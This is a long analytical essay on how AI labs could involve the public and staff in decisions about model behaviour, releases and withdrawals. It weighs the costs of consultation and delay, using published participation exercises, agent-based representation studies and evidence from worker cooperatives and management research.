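While European bodies were writing rules for AI companies, several of the companies asked the public how their models should behave. The companies didn't have to follow the answers, so they could ask widely without delaying a release. Some researchers want to give outsiders binding votes or vetoes, which could delay safety responses as well as releases.

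### From consultation to binding control

A company or other authority can consult the public for opinions, ask it to recommend a course of action, or give it binding control over the decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sorts such arrangements into six "Democracy Levels" by how much of a decision the authority has handed over.

| Level | What the public process does |
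|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the company, which decides as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision that the company can't veto |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under set conditions, such as a planned release |
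| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes |

Consultations and ordinary recommendations are at level 1 because the company may ignore them. At level 2, a company that does nothing is treated as accepting the decision, much as a German works council that misses its deadline is treated as accepting a transfer. In Schwartz's terms, the public has "voice" at level 1 and "say" at level 3.

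One company can use different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation, is at level 4 when it rules on individual posts but at level 1 when it advises on general policy.

Ovadya and colleagues also list questions to help a company choose a level. Emergencies count against choosing a higher level. Other urgent decisions can count either way, because a company can design a process to fit the time available. Level 4 saves the time a company would spend deciding whether to consult anyone, but participants still need time to make up their minds.

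### Whether participation saves money

Ovadya and colleagues argue that, for several critical kinds of decision, democratic processes would cost a company substantially less than alternatives such as a rushed response to new regulation, a forced break-up under antitrust law, or a fall in market value after the public loses trust. They give no cost figures or example of a company that saved money this way.

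A company that consults the public accepts a certain cost to guard against losses that may never happen. In an invented example, a public process costs $5 million a year and a collapse of trust would cost the company $20 billion. The process pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a collapse by 0.025 percentage points, which seems easy. If it also delays one release by 15 days, at $2 million a day, the total cost rises to $35 million and the required reduction to 0.175 percentage points. The delay can therefore cost much more than the process itself. A company might also have to pay for both consultation and regulatory compliance, because consulting the public doesn't exempt it from regulation.

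They also suggest that a public process could sometimes speed a company up. If powerful groups inside and outside the company disagree, managers may avoid making a decision, and a decision by a representative group of citizens could give them a reason to act. Some critics fear that democracy would slow AI development. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic systems can be very slow but needn't be, given enough investment in better methods. That is a hope about future methods, and there is little evidence on how well existing ones work.

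### How a public-input exercise runs

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

A survey company recruited 1,002 people who matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers supplied 21 statements, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or unclear statements, which left 275.

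The researchers chose among these by first dividing participants into two opinion groups based on how they voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, the score would be 0.36, even though about 72% of all participants would have agreed. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

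*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this, because the larger group couldn't pass a statement that the smaller one disliked. But it protects only groups large enough for the analysis to detect. Twenty people who share an unusual concern but are spread across both groups could lose every vote.

Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to rise steeply as a group approaches unanimity. Here, a threshold of about 85% gave nobody a reason to hold out, because people voted separately and statements without enough support dropped out. A list of principles can omit disputed items, but a lab deciding whether to take a dangerous model offline can't leave the question unresolved without leaving the model running.

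The researchers reworded the chosen statements as training instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped.

Both were research models, though Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. They rate the exercise at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set in advance how it would process the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them.

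OpenAI began with a grant program in May 2023 that gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop methods for collective control of AI, The Decoder reported. Many of the teams found that public opinion changes often, so a company may have to repeat an exercise to keep its results current, which would raise the total cost above that of a single exercise.

OpenAI then ran its own exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

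A researcher and an automated system separately turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure that they reflect what people meant.

Little has been published on how long these exercises take. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people on 12 February 2025, and the company reported its results on 27 August, 196 days later. If both posts concern the same exercise, it took at least that long. A meeting of experts can be quicker. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists produced a research agenda after six weeks of preparation and one day together.

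Participants' time was probably a small part of the cost. Paying 1,000 people $20 each for an hour would total $20,000, a fifth of one OpenAI grant. Most of the six months may have gone into preparing questions, analysing answers and internal review. That delay does little harm when the question is how a chatbot should discuss politics. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked participants to decide whether to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

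### AI agents as representatives

AI could shorten the process by speaking for people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other agents. After each round, a separate agent revises a draft policy.

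The researchers first ran the system with simulated people, who held 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Such quick agreement saves time but doesn't help settle real disputes, so the researchers switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

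They then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three processes in random order. The ratings show how satisfied they were, out of 10.

| Process | What the person did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI wrote the policy | 6.1 |

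Anthis and colleagues report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of a longer satisfaction questionnaire. On the table's ratings, the agents closed only 53% of the satisfaction gap (0.8 of 1.5 points).

Even in the direct discussion, people talked only to AI agents, so the experiment can't show how well the agents compare with a meeting of people. Participants were evenly split on which of the two they would prefer.

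The agents also had unequal influence. In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the budget further towards its person's wishes if that person told it to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were based on one of Anthropic's models. A company running such a system could bias the outcome through its technical settings, even without choosing who takes part. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

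How often agents consult the people they represent determines whether they lower decision costs or remove participation. Suppose a lab puts 12 questions a year to 1,000 people, and each question takes two hours to discuss.

| Method | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Everyone discusses every question | 24,000 |
| Agents hold a 15-minute interview on each question | 3,000 |
| Agents hold one 15-minute interview a year | 250 |

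The second method cuts the hours by seven-eighths, and people still give their views on every question. If people are interviewed once a year, the agents have to predict their views on matters those people may never have considered. If the simulated people represent nobody in particular, the lab gets output from its own software rather than public input.

In *CoVal*, a later OpenAI study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested such guesses by predicting preferences between new responses from the criteria that participants in the 2025 exercise had written and rated. They checked the predictions with 982 people, 685 of them from the original exercise. The criteria predicted which response an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. Stored opinions may therefore be a tolerable guide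 to what a crowd prefers but a poor substitute for asking an individual.

People also change their minds while they deliberate. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants shifted 15.4 percentage points of their own budgets after a direct discussion and 13.9 after their agents debated for them. An agent can't reconsider on a person's behalf, and the person isn't in the debate to do so. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

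AI can also quickly summarise comments that people write in their own words, but Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and present disagreement as consensus. If 200 of 10,000 comments describe a danger to one neighbourhood, a summary may fold them into a general category, even though in safety work they could be the only warning. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the software categorised their comments and letting them flag mistakes, which would use some of the time saved.

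In an emergency, agents could discuss a danger within minutes. Anthis and colleagues note that the agents could also use confidential information that a company can't share with the public. But the people they represent couldn't check how the agents used it. A lab could safely let the agents' objections trigger a pause, followed by a human review, but treating their approval as public consent to keep a model running would be much riskier.

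### Vetoes over releases and withdrawals

*The Last Vote* proposes much stronger powers. Low-risk uses of language models would need only public comment, and medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, groups such as civil society organisations and affected communities would share binding control with companies and officials, including rights of veto and appeal.

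A severity score would trigger the stronger measures. In its simplest form, the score is a weighted average of four ratings between 0 and 1: how large the harm is, how easily someone could exploit the system, how easily the incident could recur elsewhere, and how many people are exposed. If the score is above 0.6, a committee could require a consultation of 15 to 30 days before deployment. If it is above 0.8, the committee could suspend the system during a review.

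The choice of weights can decide the outcome. Suppose the first three ratings are 0.9 and exposure is 0.6. With equal weights the score is 0.825, and the committee can suspend the system. If exposure counts for 40% and the others for 20% each, the score is 0.78, and the committee can't. Stakeholders who disagree about the weights should therefore settle them before an incident.

The civil society veto would let affected communities petition for an independent review, after which the committee would have to reconsider and the company would have to show that it had reduced the risk. This is weaker than a full veto, which would let them refuse outright.

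Suppose seven groups can each veto the release of a new model that would produce $2 million of benefit a day. Delaying the release for a 30-day consultation would lose $60 million of that benefit, and the vetoes could also block a safe model altogether. If each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 30% chance that at least one will. The lab could reduce this risk by letting a group's refusal lapse unless an independent reviewer upholds it within a fixed time.

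A veto over withdrawing a model has the opposite effect. There is a reasonable argument for consulting users before a withdrawal, because a clinic that schedules its patients with a model would suffer if the model were suddenly withdrawn. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that democratic processes might decide on major changes to models that many people depend on economically or emotionally.

In the hospital example, though, staff raise the problem on day 3 and nobody can prevent the damage after day 12. If the lab must consult for 15 days before deciding, it decides on day 18 and finishes withdrawing the model on day 20, eight days too late. A single group with a veto could keep the model running even longer. The table assumes a 30-day deliberation and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster each day the dangerous model is in use.

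| | Veto over release | Veto over withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Default during deliberation | Model stays unreleased | Model stays in use |
| Cost of delay if the model is safe | $60 million in lost benefit | None |
| Expected harm during the delay if it is dangerous | None | $300 million |
| Who gains from stalling | Opponents of the model | Supporters of the model |

The clinic could have a say without being able to veto the withdrawal. A safety lead could take the model offline by day 6, and the users could then take part in a binding decision on whether to restore it. The lab could offer them an older model in the meantime.

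When stakeholders can't agree, *The Last Vote* proposes adopting the most protective assessment from the communities directly affected. This clearly means waiting on most releases, but it may not settle whether to withdraw a model already in use. For example, hospital patients would want the model off, while deaf people who use it for live captions might see its removal as the greater harm. A rule keeping the model off until the dispute ends would settle the immediate question, and people who rely on the model could ask for compensation or a substitute.

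### Too many committees

In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticised a consultancy's advice that companies set up at least seven bodies to oversee AI. Each body adds a wait for its next meeting and may be able to block a project. If a project goes through four bodies one after another, and each meets monthly, it waits about 60 days on average, even if each body approves it at the first meeting. A single joint meeting each month would cut the average wait to 15 days without excluding anyone.

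The essay's other objection is that when seven committees share responsibility, each may assume that another has done the serious checking. This is harder to fix through scheduling. If one careful reviewer has a 40% chance of spotting a hidden danger, seven equally careful and independent reviewers would have a 97% chance between them. But if each relies on the others and its own chance drops to 3%, their combined chance is only 19%, lower than that of the one careful reviewer.

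A lab can reply that it needs several kinds of expertise, and the essay accepts that deliberate friction may suit fields such as healthcare and finance. The lab could make one person responsible for the decision and give each committee a specific question. The objection is also weaker where any one committee can halt an activity, because extra committees then don't delay a halt, though they make false alarms more likely.

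### The cost of taking part

*To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD.AI website, draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. In Malawi, where researchers and local partners are building a voice-based system for reporting crises, community meetings require travel, translation and payments to participants. The essay puts these costs above typical AI development budgets, though it gives no amounts. It also cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, most of which only consulted people on narrow details.

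The essay's reply is that companies should treat the expense as protection against building a system that people reject. That is plausible for a crisis line, which works only if people call it, but the essay reports no measured savings. The cost argument is weaker for frontier labs, which have far larger budgets. One $100,000 grant from OpenAI is at most 2.5% of what experts thought the company spent on computing to investigate the July incident.

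Delay is a more serious problem than financial cost. The essay concedes that community governance is slow while crises are urgent, and recommends separating decisions that need rapid central action from those that merely seem urgent to engineers. Launch dates are often in the second group. A company may have good commercial reasons to release a model on a particular day, but waiting until the following month rarely harms outsiders.

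### Who chooses the questions

Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which promotes public deliberation, argues in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* that labs keep control even when they consult widely. She objects that they set the agenda, leave key questions off it and treat the results as advice. The article also criticises the practice, used by Anthropic's researchers, of filtering out people without knowledge of AI. Chwalisz still regards the labs' experiments as useful building blocks.

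The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI support this criticism. Both were about how a chatbot should behave, although many people also have views on whether companies should build more powerful models at all. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

Ovadya and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that public processes inside companies are worth having alongside regulation, because companies know more about their systems than governments do and can act faster. The higher levels they describe would also take some control of the agenda away from the company. At level 4, for example, it couldn't avoid a public decision by not asking for one. But the company must first agree to give up that control.

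Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using government contracts to put pressure on companies. A randomly selected council of 100 Americans would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a lab that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. Before starting their two-year terms, members would receive three months of training, which industry experts would help to prepare, so they would already know the subject when a new question arose. Members of the public could also propose a constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures.

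Frazier's council would still decide only how models behave. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly, independent of labs and national governments, to decide how fast companies develop them. The public would then decide the central question, but the assembly would need a way to make labs comply without relying on government authority.

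## Where evidence from democratic firms does not carry over to AI

Anyone who wants a citizens' assembly or a staff vote on AI could point to the good record of democratic firms. Schwartz argues that employee participation makes firms more productive and that the gain grows as workers get more say, but accepts a critic's point that no single arrangement will suit every firm. This evidence does not show that more people can have a say in AI without slowing safety responses, because AI labs differ from worker cooperatives in ways that affect both how long decisions take and the consequences of delay. As a result, the evidence from firms understates the burden of participation in some respects and overstates it in others.

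### Averages and emergencies

Schwartz cites a survey by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, in which eight in ten of America's fastest-growing firms had participation programmes. Growth rates, like the productivity and survival figures for French and Italian cooperatives, reflect thousands of decisions, so one late response to a danger may not show up in them.

Suppose a cooperative makes 200 decisions a year, and 199 take two days each while one takes 60. Its average is 2.3 days. A conventional firm that takes three days over every decision has a slower average, but it would always meet the seven-day limit in the hospital example, while the cooperative would miss it once a year. If the slow decision tends to be an urgent one, the firm studies understate how much participation delays urgent decisions. They overstate the delay if democratic firms decide quickly in emergencies and take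 their time over everything else. Nobody can tell which is true without dated records of decisions.

### Small firms and survivors

The median American worker cooperative has seven or eight members, so if each speaks for a minute about a proposal, they finish within eight minutes. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and the same round would take them 88 hours, more than two working weeks. A lab that size would need representatives, so Mondragon and the German works councils are better guides than a cooperative where everyone sits on the board.

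Labs also grow much faster. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its staff in September 2026 had been there for less than 21 months. At Isthmus, the American machinery cooperative, employees can't apply for membership until they have worked there for two years. The same rule would bar more than four-fifths of Anthropic's staff from voting. Without it, most voters would not know the history behind earlier decisions.

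Surveys also miss firms that have failed. Suppose 100 cooperatives open. Seventy take 10 days to make an urgent decision, 30 take 60 days, and 20 of the slow ones close. The average for all 100 was 25 days, but a survey of the 80 survivors would find an average of about 16. Benveniste's Italian study avoids part of this problem because it measured survival. The American surveys of meeting habits did not, so they probably understate how much time participation takes.

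### Disagreement about the goal

Members of a cooperative may disagree about hours or pay, but they all need the firm to survive. At Mondragon, Frey and colleagues found that different groups of employees seemed to converge somewhat in their views because they were all owners, though this came from an interview with a single production worker.

Majority voting works well when people disagree only about an amount. If three equal groups want to cut the working week to 25, 30 and 35 hours, a majority will prefer 30 hours to either alternative. But when people disagree about whether a lab should build a model at all, voting may never produce a stable result.

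| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Release now | Release in three months | Never release |
| Safety researchers | Release in three months | Never release | Release now |
| Opponents of the lab | Never release | Release now | Release in three months |

The opponents rank a later release last because they expect the lab to spend the three months making the model more powerful. Two groups prefer releasing now to waiting, two prefer waiting to cancelling, and two prefer cancelling to releasing now. Every option therefore loses to another, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. The groups could keep voting for months without settling on an option, or whoever sets the order of the votes could determine the result.

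Evidence from worker-owners therefore makes participation in release decisions look easier than it would be. The problem is smaller in an emergency, because all three groups would probably agree to stop a model that was helping criminals break into hospitals.

### Who bears the harm

Fagor's members lost their own jobs when the company failed, but an AI lab's mistakes can hurt millions of people who don't work there or own shares in it.

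Suppose a debate costs a company $3 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $10 million. Society gains $7 million overall. A cooperative whose members would bear 90% of the harm gains $6 million, but a lab that would bear only 10% loses $2 million, so the debate would look wasteful in a study of the lab's profits. In this respect, the usual measures of firm performance make participation look too costly, provided that it includes people who would suffer the harm or others who take their side, since giving a vote to staff alone would not have the same benefit.

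### Staff shareholdings

A cooperative's members usually share its profits, but lab employees can hold shares worth far more than their salaries. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its stock awards and options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) covered about 2.8 billion shares, worth $232.5 billion at that price, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). That averages nearly $44 million per employee, or about $43 million after subtracting what staff must pay to use their options. Former employees hold some of the options, so the average for current staff may be lower.

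Employees' holdings also vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 600 employees each held more than $100 million and 96% of staff held more than $1 million, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. These figures come from a model because Anthropic's filing doesn't disclose individual holdings.

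If a pause in training lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with $43 million in shares would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Suppose the pause also reduced the chance of a disaster that would halve the share price. The employee would come out ahead financially only if the reduction were more than 10 percentage points. Someone with no shares might support the same pause for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

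Anthropic's options give their holders little more reason to gamble than shares would. Options can encourage gambling because their holders gain if the share price rises but can't lose more than the option is worth. But Anthropic's options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so at a share price of $83 they rise and fall almost exactly as shares do.

A more serious concern is that employees who leave usually forfeit options that have not yet vested (become theirs through length of service). At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $46 billion had not vested. This gives staff a reason to avoid a dispute that could lead to the loss of their jobs.

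Selling shares reduces both pressures. In February, investors lined up $5 billion to $6 billion to buy shares from current and former staff, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. In April, Anthropic completed a sale of $4.66 billion at $25.91 a share, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). If this was the same sale, employees sold less than investors were ready to buy. Employees who waited for the listing could get more than three times that price, which may encourage others to keep their shares and so remain exposed to the cost of a pause. OpenAI's staff have had similar opportunities to sell, including a $6.6 billion sale in 2025.

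Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results. An employee with $43 million in fully vested shares who sold all 45% at $83 a share would receive about $19 million before tax. A 5% fall in the price would then cost that employee $1.2 million, and losing the job would matter much less. So wealth from past sales could make staff more willing to vote for a pause, while the shares they still hold make them less willing.

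Evidence from cooperatives can't show which effect is stronger, because their members rarely own anything that could lose as much value overnight as lab shares. It probably understates the decision costs of a staff vote on pausing. However, many lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* even though they probably owned shares that could lose value.

Outside shareholders may also resist a pause. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asks who will keep the authority to slow or stop Anthropic's next model once the company is public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and that some investors might value the shares less as a result. This duty gives directors a legal reason to consider people outside the company without giving those people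 a vote.

### Secrecy

The owners of Isthmus could discuss an overcrowded workshop without putting anybody in danger. A lab deciding whether to withdraw a model may need to explain how the model breaks into a particular system that nobody has fixed yet. If each person who knows the details has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them, the risk of a leak is about 1% with ten people and about 63% with 1,000. The evidence from firms therefore understates the risk of broad participation in decisions that depend on dangerous information.

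At a listed company, news of a possible pause could also move the share price. Anthropic has partly solved this problem for its staff. After two early opportunities to sell, most employees must set the number of shares, price and date of any sale in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many must then wait 60 days before the sale, twice the legal minimum. A wealth adviser to Anthropic employees said this could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff, who would have less chance to trade on it.

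The trading rule doesn't cover a citizens' panel. A panel member who learned of a pause before investors did could bet against the lab's shares or tip off a friend. The lab could ask members not to trade, but their trades would be much harder to check than its employees' sales.

Neither problem rules out public involvement. A panel can decide in advance what kinds of danger justify withdrawing a model, without learning about any specific weakness. A few trusted outsiders could then examine the secret evidence and judge whether it meets the panel's standard.

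### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Once a lab publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and the lab can't recall the copies. A lab that runs the model on its own computers can still withdraw it.

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm a month. If the lab can withdraw it after a month, the expected harm is $5 million. If the lab has published the weights and the harm lasts five years, the expected harm is $300 million. A month's debate that costs $60 million and catches half of such mistakes would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm in the first case and $150 million in the second, so it is worth its cost only when the lab can't reverse the release. Most evidence from firms concerns decisions that managers can at least partly correct, so it makes deliberation before an irreversible release look too costly.

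*Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 strategic decisions at British firms. One executive at each firm rated how fast it had decided, and another rated the quality of the decision. In fast-changing markets, quick decisions tended to be better where resources and opportunities were plentiful, and worse where conditions were hostile. Shepherd and colleagues argue that a firm with plenty of resources can correct a bad choice, while a firm in a hostile market may not get the chance. They did not study irreversible releases, and executives' ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, but the same reasoning applies to published model weights, which a lab cannot recall.

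Gerlsbeck and Herzog see democratic bodies as good at revising their decisions, but this advantage is of little use for a release that nobody can undo. In that respect, evidence from democratic firms makes participation look more useful than it would be for AI labs.

### Competition between labs

Cooperatives have competitors too, so studies of their productivity and survival already reflect some of the business lost to faster rivals. These studies don't measure the harm to the public if a careful AI lab loses its lead to a reckless one. If falling behind would cause such harm, the evidence from firms understates the harm from delay.

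If a lab is 60 days ahead and each debate delays its next model by 14 days, it falls behind after the fifth debate. Whether this makes the world less safe depends on the rival. Suppose only the leading model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster, with a 1% chance if the careful lab leads and a 2% chance if the rival leads. A debate would lower the careful lab's risk to 0.5%. If the debate has a one in five chance of handing the rival the lead, the overall risk falls from 1% to 0.8%. If it has a one in two chance, the overall risk rises to 1.25%. The debate lowers the overall risk if the chance of losing the lead is below one in three.

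Labs have reason to exaggerate this danger, because it gives them a public-spirited excuse for a decision that also makes them money. Each lab may think it is more careful than its rivals. Delaying a release need not delay research on the next model, so a debate may shorten the lead by much less than 14 days.

If the rival paused for the same 14 days, the lead would stay at 60 days and both labs would have time to deliberate. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. A slowdown on those terms answers the argument about rivals, but requiring the labs to agree gives every leading lab something close to a veto, as under Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity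 rule.

### Does consultation slow decisions at all?

Most of these arguments assume that consulting more people takes longer, but some research on managers suggests otherwise. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when their technology was changing rapidly. Eisenhardt's team interviewed every member of top management and timed major decisions from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to a commitment to act.

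| Firm | Employees | Months to decide | How the decision came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | 150 | 1.5 for each of two decisions | Chief executive decided after hearing everyone |
| Forefront | 90 | 2 | Team sought agreement, then chief executive decided |
| Zap | 500 | 3 | Team sought agreement, with chief executive to decide if it failed |
| Promise | 185 | 4 | Same method as Zap |
| Omicron | 192 | 12, then 6 | Team waited for consensus, then chief executive chose alone |
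| Neutron | 200 | 12 | Team changed course when its own product ran late |
| Alpha | 50 | 12 | Chief executive chose alone before a deadline |
| Presidential | 462 | 18 | Team waited for consensus until opponents left |

Eisenhardt reports averages of 2.8 months for the four fast firms and 14 for the slow ones. The durations in the table average 2.4 and 12, but either way the slow firms took five times as long.

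Eisenhardt found no link between decision speed and how concentrated power was in the chief executive. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year, and then the other managers rejected it. At Presidential, the head of research said that consensus had in effect given everyone a veto. The fast firms all used a method that one manager called "consensus with qualification". The whole team tried to agree, and if it couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the manager responsible for that area.

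The fast firms also considered several options at once. When its preferred partner left negotiations, Zap quickly made a deal with its second choice, and it had bank credit in reserve. A lab could prepare to restrict a model while debating whether to withdraw it. Managers at the fast firms held an average of 2.5 regular meetings a week to review operations, compared with one at the slow firms. Triumph also held forums where junior staff could warn senior managers of problems early.

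Later research is more mixed. In *Corporate Control and the Speed of Strategic Business Unit Decision Making*, Kownatzki, Walter and colleagues (2013) review two studies in which centralised authority made decisions faster, while formal procedures and larger firm size made them slower. A lab that adds several formal stages of consultation may therefore slow its decisions. But in their own study of five multinational companies, they found that business units decided more slowly when headquarters imposed a strategy on them. Clear goals, rewards and headquarters' control of the decision process made decisions faster, partly through participation.

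*Fast and high-quality decision-making*, by Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, argues that top teams make faster and better decisions when their members share information and deliberate closely. Managers who have the same information spend less time on internal politics. This study and *Deciding Fast* each analysed 117 decisions, so they may use the same data and shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

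Together these studies suggest that consulting a small group of informed colleagues need not slow a decision much, and may speed it up, if somebody can end the discussion. They don't show that this holds for consulting thousands of employees or the public. Eisenhardt's team interviewed only five to nine people at each firm. Even the fastest decisions took six weeks, far too long for the hospital example.

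### What does carry over

Delegation is the practice most likely to carry over, because it reduces delays from waiting for a large meeting, whatever the participants want. Isthmus, the Mondragon cooperatives and Eisenhardt's fast firms all use it, although they differ in size, ownership and industry. If a lab lets a safety lead act at once and answer to a wider body afterwards, that body should include people with no financial stake in the lab, because insiders may hold shares and the lab's decisions can harm outsiders.

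Time-limited consultation, like the German works councils' one-week limit on transfers, carries over to AI because it removes the reward for stalling even when people disagree about the goal. "Consensus with qualification" has a similar effect without a fixed date. In the three-group example, a deadline would end the cycle of votes if the rule named someone to decide, though the groups would still disagree.

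A low threshold for stopping work, as on Toyota's assembly lines, can also carry over to AI where a stop is easy to reverse and the harm it prevents is not. But a large lab would have to check alarms quickly. If each of 5,300 employees stopped a training run by mistake once in ten years, the lab would have 530 false alarms a year. If it had 20 similar runs and each false alarm stopped one of them for an hour, it would lose about 0.3% of its training time, or roughly one day a year. If each check took a full day, it would lose more than 26 days a year.
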